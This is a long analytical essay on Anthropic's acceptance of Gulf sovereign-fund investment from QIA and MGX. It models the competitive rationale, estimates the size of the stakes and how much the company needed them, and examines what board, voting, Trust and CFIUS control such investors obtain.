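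A simple model shows when the defence works. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each take Gulf money or abstain. If only one takes it, that company gains an advantage worth 3 points and its rival loses 3 points. If both take it, neither is ahead. Suppose also that both companies care about the harm done by Gulf influence over AI, so each company that takes the money lowers both scores by 2 points. The numbers are invented, and higher scores are better.

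| | B abstains | B takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A takes the money** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B abstains, A gets 1 by taking the money and 0 by abstaining. If B takes the money, A gets −4 by taking it too and −5 by abstaining. The same is true for B, so each is better off taking the money whatever the other does. Both take it and end up with −4, although a ban would have given them both 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a company in this position can sincerely ask for a ban while seeking money from an Emirati fund.

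The result depends on the size of the advantage, *a*, and the harm, *c*. Taking the money changes a company's own score by *a* − *c*, whatever the other company does. Both companies prefer a ban whenever *c* is above zero. The defence therefore works only if *c* is above zero but smaller than *a*. If *c* is larger than *a*, a company should refuse the money even if the other takes it.

The table also assumes that both companies want a ban, but Anthropic's competitors may not have wanted one. According to the memo, as Oladimeji reports it, other companies typically held that they could run their largest training runs, at five gigawatts, in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A company that sees no harm in Gulf involvement has a *c* of zero and no reason to want a rule. Anthropic would still lose by abstaining alone, so it still has a reason to take the money. But the "collective" failure then looks more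 like a disagreement that Anthropic lost than a failure to coordinate. Anthropic had also lost in Washington two months earlier, when the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule.

### Where the defence breaks down

The model treats everything as a gain or a loss that a company can add up, but some acts are wrong whatever others do. A company that sold a secret police force the software to find dissidents could not excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have made the sale. If selling shares to an authoritarian state is wrong in the same way, the table is irrelevant.

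Selling shares to a Gulf fund is probably not wrong in quite the way that selling it a tool of repression would be, because a share gives its buyer money later. A fund that Anthropic turned away could invest in OpenAI or xAI instead, as MGX has also done. Refusing would therefore have made the rulers of Abu Dhabi only a little poorer, if at all. But Anthropic would not have been the one enriching them, which matters to people who hold a company responsible for what it takes part in as well as for what it changes. Amodei reasons about consequences throughout the reported parts of the memo, and he treats enriching dictators as one harm to weigh against others.

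The defence can also fail if taking the money makes a ban less likely. Suppose B already takes it and a ban would return both companies to 0. If A abstains and campaigns, and the ban has a 50% chance of passing, A's expected score is −2.5, half of −5. If A takes the money, it scores −4 unless the ban passes, so taking it is better only if the chance of a ban stays above 37.5%. A drop from 50% to 35% would be enough to make it a mistake. But if the ban had less than a 20% chance even with A abstaining, A would do better to take the money, even if doing so reduced that chance to zero.

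In July 2025 a US ban on Gulf investment in AI companies almost certainly had no chance of being adopted. The president had just toured the region with the heads of AI and chip companies to promote business there. Anthropic could hardly have made a ban less likely by seeking Gulf money. The worry about losing credibility is more serious for the chip controls it was campaigning for, which had better prospects.

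Amodei has himself argued that one company's restraint can change what others do. In the July interview he described a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example and its competitors follow. He cited responsible scaling policies, in which developers publish the safety measures they commit to taking as their models become more capable. Anthropic published the first one, and within months, he said, employees at other companies were using it to persuade their own leaders to do the same. By this reasoning, publicly refusing Gulf money might have helped employees at OpenAI or xAI who were uneasy about it, and accepting it deprived them of an argument.

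Yet he said in the same interview that if one company slowed down, the others would not stop, and neither would America's geopolitical adversaries. The two views are consistent if companies follow an example only when they give up little by doing so. A competitor can write a safety policy in a few months and lose little by it. It would give up far more by turning down a share of $100 billion, and a competitor that had already taken the money would have had to stop seeking more. Probably few would have followed Anthropic. Still, Amodei's own theory gave him a reason to consider the example a refusal might set, which the published extracts of the memo do not discuss.

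A third problem is that the argument "our competitors do it" sets no limit on what a company can justify. If OpenAI's Gulf money justifies Anthropic's, then OpenAI's Gulf data centre might justify an Anthropic one too, and so on for whatever OpenAI does next. Each company can also point to the others, so the excuse gets stronger every time one of them uses it. A company that relies on it needs to say in advance where it will stop, and why the same reasoning would not justify going further.

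In the memo, Anthropic does rule out building data centres in the region. In the model, a data centre brings more advantage and more harm than an investment. If a data centre's advantage were worth 5 points and its harm 6, a company would refuse to build one even if its rival went ahead. It could still take an investment with an advantage of 3 and a harm of 2, so accepting the money and refusing the data centre is consistent. But Anthropic will keep refusing only as long as it judges the harm of a data centre to be greater than the advantage, and competition increases the advantage. If rivals could train much larger models in Abu Dhabi than anyone could in the United States, Anthropic would face considerable pressure to reconsider.

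Anthropic's limits on the money itself are much less clear. Amodei's plan was to see how much Anthropic could get without conditions. The extracts give no maximum for any one fund or for the Gulf as a whole, and no way for Anthropic to tell that it had come to depend on its investors. They also give no circumstances in which it would stop taking money from a fund that had asked for nothing improper. "Hold firm if they ask" covers an open demand, but it gives less guidance if nobody asks and Anthropic's executives begin to consider what a future investor would like.

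### Whether Anthropic needed the defence

Anthropic's export control proposals would not have forbidden it from taking Gulf money, so it did not need to explain why it was not following them. The proposals covered chips and data centres, not shareholders in AI companies, and even the diffusion rule would have left QIA free to buy Anthropic's shares.

The memo's "race to the bottom" fits data centres better than shares, because Amodei's reported complaint was that competitors were willing to train their largest models in the Gulf, which Anthropic opposed and would not do. He wrote that this put Anthropic at "a significant disadvantage" and that it had to make up some of the difference "while remaining less objectionable". Gulf investment was meant as the milder substitute. Anthropic refused the part of its rivals' approach that it thought most dangerous, and took the money partly to offset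 the disadvantage of refusing.

That answers the simplest charge of hypocrisy, but not two others. In 2024 Amodei said that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, which is a broader aim than keeping chips out of the wrong hands. An authoritarian state with influence over a leading developer could work against that aim even if it owned no chips. In his remark about soft power, Amodei conceded that investors might gain some.

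The other difficulty is that in 2024 Anthropic's executives reportedly saw a national security reason to stop a Saudi fund from buying FTX's shares in Anthropic, which by Amodei's account carried no votes. If only hardware matters, there was no such reason. The executives may have seen a danger specific to Saudi Arabia, or they may have decided by 2025 that the earlier refusal was too strict. The standard may also have changed because refusing Gulf money would now deprive Anthropic of funds, whereas the money from the 2024 sale was going to FTX's customers.

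## How much Gulf money has Anthropic taken, and did it need it?

Neither Anthropic nor its Gulf investors have disclosed how much the investors paid for their shares. QIA bought shares in three funding rounds. MGX bought shares in two, and again when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. A rough estimate based on MGX's reported profit suggests that the two funds supplied less than a tenth of the roughly $141 billion Anthropic had raised before the listing. Anthropic had good reason to want Gulf money in July 2025, but by the time MGX joined a round in February 2026, Anthropic could almost certainly have raised enough elsewhere.

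### The investments

Anthropic first took Gulf money from QIA, in the Series F round it announced on 2 September 2025. Anthropic (2025) named QIA among 19 "significant" investors, after the three US firms that led the round. Bloomberg described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic "had previously ignored".

MGX invested in Anthropic's Series G round in February 2026. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the round with the US firm Coatue. Anthropic listed MGX as one of five co-leads and QIA as one of 30 significant investors. A lead investor normally helps set the price and provides a large part of the money, but seven firms shared that role, so being a co-lead is weak evidence of how much MGX invested.

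Both Gulf funds took part in Series H in May 2026, as Darasha and The National reported, but neither was among the ten firms that led or co-led the round. MGX then bought more shares in the public offering, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, and to no Gulf funds (Anthropic, 2026).

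| Share sale | Amount raised | Valuation | QIA | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | "Significant" investor; sum not public | Not named |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | "Significant" investor; sum not public | Co-lead; "hundreds of millions" under discussion beforehand, final sum not public |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Took part; sum not public | Took part; sum not public |
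| Public offering, November 2026 | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion privately | About $1.5 trillion | No purchase reported | Bought more; sum not public |

The valuations include the new money. The last one is an estimate based on the offer price of $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives a value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. That count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Counting only existing shares gives a lower value, about $1.1 trillion at $85 a share.

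### The size of the stakes

The only public clue to the size of a single Gulf investment is Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), published shortly before Anthropic announced Series G. It cited anonymous sources who said MGX would contribute "hundreds of millions of dollars", though the amount could still change. If MGX paid $500 million, it supplied 1.7% of the round and got 0.13% of the company. That would pay for about twelve days of Anthropic's compute at the $1.25 billion a month that Semafor reported.

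There is no such clue for QIA. Anthropic named 22 investors in Series F, so an equal split would have been about $590 million each. Lead investors usually pay more than the others, which would put QIA's share below that average, but this is little better than a guess. At the Series F valuation, $500 million would have bought 0.27% of Anthropic.

These percentages shrink each time Anthropic sells new shares to somebody else. This is called dilution, and for a shareholder who buys nothing in the new round it works like this:

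new percentage = old percentage × (1 − money raised ÷ valuation after the round)

For a stake of 0.13% before Series H, that gives 0.13% × (1 − 65/965), or about 0.12%. In November Anthropic issued another 1.4 billion shares, about 8% of the new total, which would have reduced the stake to about 0.11%. But the share price rose much faster than the percentage fell, so the same $500 million stake would have been worth about $1.2 billion after Series H and just under $2 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Shares issued to employees and lenders in between would make the true figures somewhat lower.

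Dilution therefore slightly reduces an investor's share of the company, but the investor doesn't necessarily lose money. An investor that wants to keep its percentage has to buy again in every round, which may be one reason both funds kept investing.

### MGX's gain at the listing

Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had gained about $20 billion, at the first day's closing price of $97.17, on shares it had not sold. That gain is far too large to have come from an investment of a few hundred million dollars in February.

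A dollar invested in Series G was worth at most about $3.95 at that close, a dollar invested in Series H about $1.67, and a dollar spent in the public offering $1.17. Even $1 billion in Series G would have produced a gain of less than $3 billion. To make the other $17 billion, MGX would have had to invest about $25 billion in Series H, nearly 40% of a round it neither led nor co-led. Much of the gain must therefore come from shares that MGX got at lower prices, probably before Series G, unless it invested far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected.

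Reports disagree about whether MGX held a stake in Anthropic before the February deal. EnterpriseAM wrote that month that QIA had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until then. But Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake when it co-led Series G, and Bloomberg described the February deal as "adding to its commitment". The size of the gain supports Varghese and Bloomberg.

One possible source is the 2024 FTX sale, in which the Mubadala-linked company ATIC agreed to pay nearly $500 million for Anthropic shares, according to the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks. Mubadala helped found MGX and could have passed the shares on to it. We can estimate their value today from the holding of Hussain Sajwani, an Emirati developer who paid $50 million in the same sale. Gulf News cites a Forbes estimate of $1.9 billion for his whole Anthropic stake, nearly three-quarters of it from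 FTX. His FTX shares would then be worth about $1.4 billion, or 28 times what he paid. At the same multiple, ATIC's shares would be worth about $14 billion. Sajwani's own valuation is higher, but it is a worse guide because he has bought more shares in every round since.

If MGX now owns ATIC's shares, they would explain about two-thirds of its gain. There is no public record of such a transfer, and MGX may instead have bought early shares from employees or other investors. Either way, the money for those shares went to the sellers rather than Anthropic, so MGX's profit is not a direct measure of how much Gulf money Anthropic took.

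MGX's stake must be worth more than its $20 billion gain, and $20 billion was 1.1% of Anthropic on the fully diluted count. Adding several billion dollars for what MGX paid gives a stake of between 1% and 2%. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two of the US venture firms that did best, each held about $25 billion at the offer price, according to Dina. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 界面, also places MGX among the largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners.

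A US prospectus has to name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes the large holdings in Anthropic's amended filing and mentions no Gulf fund. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, adds that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors and that none of them owns more than 5%. MGX is very unlikely to own more than that. Five per cent of the existing shares would have been worth about $63 billion at the first day's close. With a gain of $20 billion, MGX would have paid $43 billion for them, nearly as much as its entire $49 billion first fund, which has invested in 14 companies.

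### Gulf money beside everything else

Comparing the Gulf funds with other investors requires a guess at the Gulf total. ICONIQ, a US investment firm that led or co-led all three private rounds, put in more than $6 billion from 2025 and held over $26 billion of shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Its gain of about $20 billion is the same as MGX's. If MGX invested about as much as ICONIQ and QIA invested a few billion dollars, the two Gulf funds supplied roughly $10 billion. This estimate could be wrong by several billion dollars in either direction.

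If the guess of $10 billion is right, Gulf money made up about 7% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic still had $131 billion of that on hand, so it could have returned all the Gulf money and kept more than $120 billion. If the Gulf total was instead $20 billion, it would have kept $111 billion.

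The largest outside holders are American technology companies. Amazon's and Google's shares were together worth about $316 billion the day after the listing, roughly ten times any plausible value for MGX's stake. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares in the November private sale, as much as the two Gulf funds may have invested in all the earlier rounds combined. Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares in that sale, and part of the money they had already promised went into Series G.

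Google's and Amazon's money also comes with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which examines the contracts filed with the prospectus, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade (Fortune, 2026). In its filing, quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

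This is a reasonable argument for finding investors outside the technology industry. A Gulf fund does not sell Anthropic its chips or compete with Claude, and more money from such investors makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google. But pension funds, asset managers and Singapore's two state funds offer the same advantage, and dozens of such investors took part in the same rounds, so Anthropic did not need the UAE or Qatar in particular for that.

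### What Anthropic could know in July 2025

Amodei's July 2025 memo should be judged by what he could know when he wrote it. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. But in the third quarter, according to Dina, the company earned only 68 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, so it had to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

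Anthropic's most recent funding round, in March, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The $100 billion that Amodei thought was available in the Middle East was nearly 30 times what that round had raised. Even the March valuation looked risky to some of the investors who bought in. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) retells a TechCrunch account of how Notable Capital, a US venture firm, decided to invest. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few weeks earlier, and Notable had never invested at such a high valuation in 25 years.

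Anyone who expected training costs to rise tenfold a year could reasonably doubt that ordinary investors would keep up. On that view, Gulf money was a kind of insurance. If revenue had stalled or venture investors had lost interest in AI, Anthropic would have wanted a relationship with an investor who could provide a very large sum, and that precaution was sensible even if it proved unnecessary.

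The best reason for Anthropic to have taken Qatari money in September 2025 is that Amodei wanted money without conditions, and the company was more likely to get it while other investors were willing to buy. If Anthropic had approached the Gulf only after others refused, it could have run short of cash and had to accept the terms it was offered. This reason holds regardless of how much QIA paid.

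But there were already signs that other investors would invest enough. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in eight months. Six weeks after the memo, Series F raised nearly four times as much as the March round, at three times the valuation, and only one of its 22 named investors was from the Gulf. A round that large takes weeks to arrange, so Amodei probably knew something of this demand when he wrote to staff. His claim that it would be "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital was plausible in July but looked weaker by September.

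### What happened afterwards

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion by the time of its Series G in February 2026. Bloomberg had expected the round to raise more than $20 billion, and it raised $30 billion, including part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. If MGX invested $500 million, the round would have raised $29.5 billion without it.

Anthropic's need for Gulf money shrank further over the next few months. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. In that quarter it earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from 68 cents a year earlier. The November listing brought in $91.6 billion from the public and $26 billion from the private sale. MGX's purchase in the offering can hardly have mattered to Anthropic's finances, because the shares rose 17%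 on the first day and other investors would gladly have bought them.

A large cash balance doesn't prove that a company has more money than it needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion, six times the cash it had on hand in October, and expects it to need still more. Anthropic can also put off some of its costs, because Broadcom, which makes chips for AI data centres, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The 9% interest on those notes is added to the debt rather than being paid in cash. Amodei was right that the cost of staying at the frontier would keep rising steeply.

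That makes outside capital necessary, but it adds little to the case for taking Gulf money. $10 billion is just over 1% of the $800 billion in commitments. Anthropic will have to pay for most of the rest out of revenue, and if it can't, another investment the size of those MGX and QIA have made so far would not cover the shortfall. Only a pool close to the $100 billion in the memo would make much difference, and Anthropic does not seem to have drawn on anything near that amount.

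Another concern in the memo was that Anthropic would fall behind competitors that took Gulf money. Those competitors did take it on a larger scale than Anthropic. MGX co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. Anthropic nevertheless passed OpenAI in May 2026 to become the most valuable AI company in Silicon Valley, The National reported. Investors were paying for growth in its revenue, which came largely from selling Claude to businesses.

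Anthropic therefore needed the money most when it took Qatar's first investment and least when it took most of Abu Dhabi's, which would have been easier to replace. Abu Dhabi's investment also conflicted more sharply with Anthropic's campaign, because the UAE is making a greater effort than Qatar to buy American chips on a very large scale.

### Whether a Gulf bidder improved the terms

Even if an investor's own money is easy to replace, other investors may offer more because it is willing to buy. In Series G, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, selling about 7.9% of the company. Suppose the price would have been 1% lower without MGX and QIA. Anthropic would have had to sell slightly more of the company to raise the same $30 billion, which would have cost existing shareholders about $280 million, more than half the size of a $500 million investment.

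There is no public evidence that Gulf demand raised the price of Anthropic's shares, since Anthropic has not released the bids. Any such effect was probably small by 2026, because Anthropic seems to have sold shares for less than investors would have paid. Its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion within four months of Series G, so many investors in that round would probably have paid more if Anthropic had insisted. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) cites an estimate by Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, that Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion at its listing by selling shares below what the market was willing to pay on the first day.

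The effect is harder to rule out in September 2025, when Anthropic was asking investors to accept three times its valuation of six months earlier. A fund with more than $500 billion may have reassured the others that somebody could keep investing in later rounds. But ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed led the round, so they are more likely to have set the price.

With hindsight, this capital was also very expensive for Anthropic. If MGX did invest $500 million in February, the shares it got were worth nearly $2 billion nine months later, and the gain of about $1.5 billion would otherwise have gone to the other shareholders. Borrowing the same sum for nine months at the 9% that Broadcom charges would have cost about $34 million. However, Anthropic could not have drawn cash from Broadcom, and it would have had to repay any loan even if the business failed. Selling shares was therefore the safer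 choice for a company that did not know how fast it would grow, although by February 2026 Anthropic had a much better idea of its growth.

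## What formal control does a Gulf investor get?

A Gulf investor gets very little formal control, as far as the public record shows. Neither MGX nor QIA has a seat on Anthropic's board, and since the November 2026 listing outside shareholders have lacked the votes to elect a director against the founders' wishes. MGX probably has between 1% and a little over 2% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It is harder to tell what either fund may have negotiated privately before the listing.

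### The rights a shareholder can hold

Most shares carry a vote as well as a claim on profits. Investors in private companies often bargain for more than that. Their rights can include:

- *Votes.* Shareholders elect directors and approve major changes, such as a merger or a new charter.
- *A board seat.* Directors appoint the chief executive, vote on the largest decisions and read confidential papers. A director owes legal duties to the company, even if a particular fund nominated them.
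- *An observer seat.* An observer attends board meetings and usually reads the same papers, but has no vote.
- *A veto.* The company may need an investor's consent before it sells itself, for example, or issues shares that rank ahead of the investor's.
- *Information.* A private company may promise its larger investors regular accounts, budgets or briefings.

Observer and veto rights carry different risks at an AI developer. An observer from a state fund could learn what the next model can do but couldn't change it. A veto could let a fund block a deal, even if the fund knew nothing about the technology. In the July 2025 memo, Amodei proposed a "purely financial" investment, which would exclude both rights.

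### The board before the listing

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in October 2026. It had seven seats. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in private funding rounds normally buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the US venture firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from ordinary shareholders, filled the other four seats, one of which was vacant. None of the six directors represented a Gulf fund.

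The vacancy on the seven-seat board gave Razavi, the investors' director, more influence than one seat normally would. The chief executive broke ties, so Razavi and the two Amodeis could have outvoted the Trust's three directors. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions also needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board, meaning five of seven directors. That rule was gone by October, but issuing some kinds of new shares without Razavi's approval still triggered protections for existing investors.

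MGX and QIA could have helped choose this director only if their preferred shares carried votes, and some preferred shares evidently did not. Even with votes, they would have been two of several hundred investors.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a structure that would give the co-founders collective voting control in most matters. Nobody has published how the Gulf funds voted, if they could vote. They had a good financial reason to agree, because the listing would let them sell their shares easily.

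### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the listing, sets out five classes of shares, only two of which carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
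| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers matters that go to all shareholders, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, there are three such directors, and the Trust elects the other four. The founders' single share is enough to decide all three elections. Investors therefore no longer have a seat to fill themselves, and the listing reduced the Gulf funds' formal power.

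Anthropic can't dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock, and the founders keep their votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders will generally not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of shares.

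The founders could lose this control in two ways. If no majority of them agrees on how to cast their share's votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that owns it. Class A holders would then choose three directors, but the Trust would still choose four.

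### What 1% of the stock is worth in votes

Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google's at 13.4%, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. Together that is 28%. If every other share were Class A, that class would make up 72% of the stock. A shareholder's voting power is then:

share of the general vote = 49.9% × (Class A shares held ÷ all Class A shares)

An investor with 1% of all the stock, held in Class A, has 49.9% × 1/72, or about 0.7%, of the vote. The founders' special share carries about half the vote, but the non-voting shares partly offset this for Class A holders by leaving fewer shares to divide the rest.

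Others besides Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so the real figure is a little higher. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately in November also received Class N shares. If they paid the public offer price of $83, they got about 313 million shares, including about 120 million for Google that are already counted in its 13.4%.

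Anthropic's market value implies that it had about 13 billion existing shares after the listing. The calculation then becomes:

| | Billions of shares |
|---|---|
| All existing shares | 13.0 |
| Less Amazon and Google | −3.64 |
| Less the Public Benefit Fund | −0.85 |
| Less the other private buyers | −0.19 |
| Class A shares | about 8.3 |

One percent of the stock is 130 million shares, which would carry about 0.8% of the general vote (49.9% × 0.13/8.32). Microsoft and Nvidia may also hold Class N shares from earlier rounds, which would raise that figure slightly further.

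By the same method, MGX would have between 1.2% and 2.2% of the general vote. The low figure comes from its reported gain of $20 billion, which at $97.17 a share means it held at least 206 million shares. The high figure assumes it owned 2% of the company on the fully diluted count, or about 360 million shares.

That assumes all its shares are Class A. The ones it bought in the public offering are, but some older ones may not be, particularly if MGX took over FTX's former shares, which Amodei described as non-voting. There is no comparable estimate for QIA. Each $1 billion of Class A shares at the first day's closing price carried about 0.06% of the vote.

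A 2% vote can decide only a close contest, and close contests are very unlikely because the founders hold about 60% of the general vote. Besides their special share, they own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together, which carry roughly 10 points of that total. If MGX, QIA and every other outside holder of Class A shares voted together, they would still lose by about 60 to 40.

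If the founders fell out, the special share would follow the Class A split, and MGX's voting weight would rise to between 2.5% and 4.3%. That is roughly the weight of a single founder's personal holding, which would carry about 2.9%. The election would be for a minority of the board.

Shareholders also have some power in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, anyone with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type can sue the directors for failing to do so. Both Gulf funds surely qualify, as do many other investors, but Delaware gives directors wide discretion over how they balance these interests.

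### Who can change the Trust

The Trust matters more than the general vote because it chooses most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the Class T shares at the end of its Series C round, and the number of directors those shares could elect grew over time.

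Existing trustees, not shareholders, appoint new trustees, so a Gulf fund gets no say in the appointments, however many shares it buys. The trustees decide by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Each trustee serves a one-year term that the Trust can renew without limit. At the time of the listing, one seat was vacant and the other four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

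Accounts differ on how much the trustees can do directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the Trust acts through the board. loops explains that, under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The directors the Trust had elected could then try to prevent those actions.

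A board majority that a hostile state investor had no part in choosing would be a useful protection. A fund that tried to buy control, or to obtain a powerful model as part of a deal, would have to get past that majority.

The protection depends on the rules for changing it. Before the listing, converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But Anthropic's original design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In principle, investors who disliked the Trust could have joined together to weaken it.

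Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that in the listed company, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote on limited matters such as this. Rijo found in the contracts that employees lose those shares if they leave to work for a rival. On Mowshowitz's reading, MGX could not overrule the Trust without the founders, who would not need its votes to do so.

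This protects well against a shareholder who wants to take power by buying votes, but less well against the founders, who also decide whether to seek Gulf money. If the founders wanted to please an investor and the Trust objected, the employees would decide. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### When US law treats a stake as passive

US investment law gives a second way to judge these stakes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it.

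CFIUS has long had the power to review deals that give a foreign investor control of a US business. In 2018, Congress extended its reach to smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review one of these, however small, if the investor gets any of the following:

- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate somebody for either;
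- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

Anthropic is very probably a business of this kind. "Critical technology" includes much of what the US places under export control, and in the summer of 2026 the US applied export controls to some of Anthropic's models.

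Under these rules, ordinary votes do not count as involvement, and a company's financial figures do not count as technical information. MGX's directors could therefore review the growth of Anthropic's revenue in October 2026, and the investment would still be passive. It would no longer be passive if they received unpublished details of how a new model works.

The older rules on control use "passive" in a stricter sense. They exempt a stake of 10% or less only if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment and has no plan to control the company.

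Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but state-backed investors must file in some cases. One rule requires a filing when an investor acquires at least 25% of the voting interest in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. The governments of the UAE and Abu Dhabi count as one state under this rule. If voting interest is measured by Anthropic's general vote, an investor would need about half of all Class A shares to reach 25%. Those shares would have cost about $405 billion at the first day's closing price, more than the value of Mubadala's portfolio at the end of 2025.

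The other rule has no minimum percentage. It requires a filing if an investor gets control of a business, or any of the three rights listed above, and the business would need a US license to export its critical technology to that investor. An observer seat could therefore oblige MGX to file even if it owned 0.1% of Anthropic. The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes, and the penalty for failing to do so can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

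State funds therefore have a strong reason to ask only for shares. MGX can hold more than $20 billion of Anthropic's stock without a mandatory filing, provided that it has no role on the board and no access to the technology. Amodei probably gave up little in the negotiations by insisting on a purely financial investment, since anything more would have brought delay and scrutiny for both sides. For the same reason, the funds' lack of board seats is weak evidence that Anthropic would refuse a demand that was easy to grant under US law.

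### Faster reviews for allied investors

In a February 2025 memorandum, *America First Investment Policy*, President Trump promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner states if they keep their distance from US adversaries such as China. He also welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, which he described as investment without governance rights or access to non-public technology.

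The Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would set up the fast track. In February 2026 it asked for public comments on a "Known Investor" programme, in which regular investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to submit. The programme could speed up reviews for a fund such as MGX, which invests in many US technology companies. But it would not widen the definition of a passive stake, so an observer seat at Anthropic would still bring the investment under CFIUS's jurisdiction.

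An older exemption does more for qualifying investors from a few close allies. It frees them from the extended rules on small stakes and from mandatory filing. The Treasury made Australia, Britain and Canada eligible in 2020 and New Zealand in 2022, but not the UAE or Qatar.

US law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so the public might never find out if CFIUS has reviewed either fund's stake in Anthropic. The lack of an announcement doesn't show that officials never reviewed these investments, or that they did and found no problem.

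### Promises outside the charter

Contracts can give an investor rights beyond those attached to its shares, as Amazon's and Google's financing agreements with Anthropic do. No comparable agreement with MGX or QIA is public.

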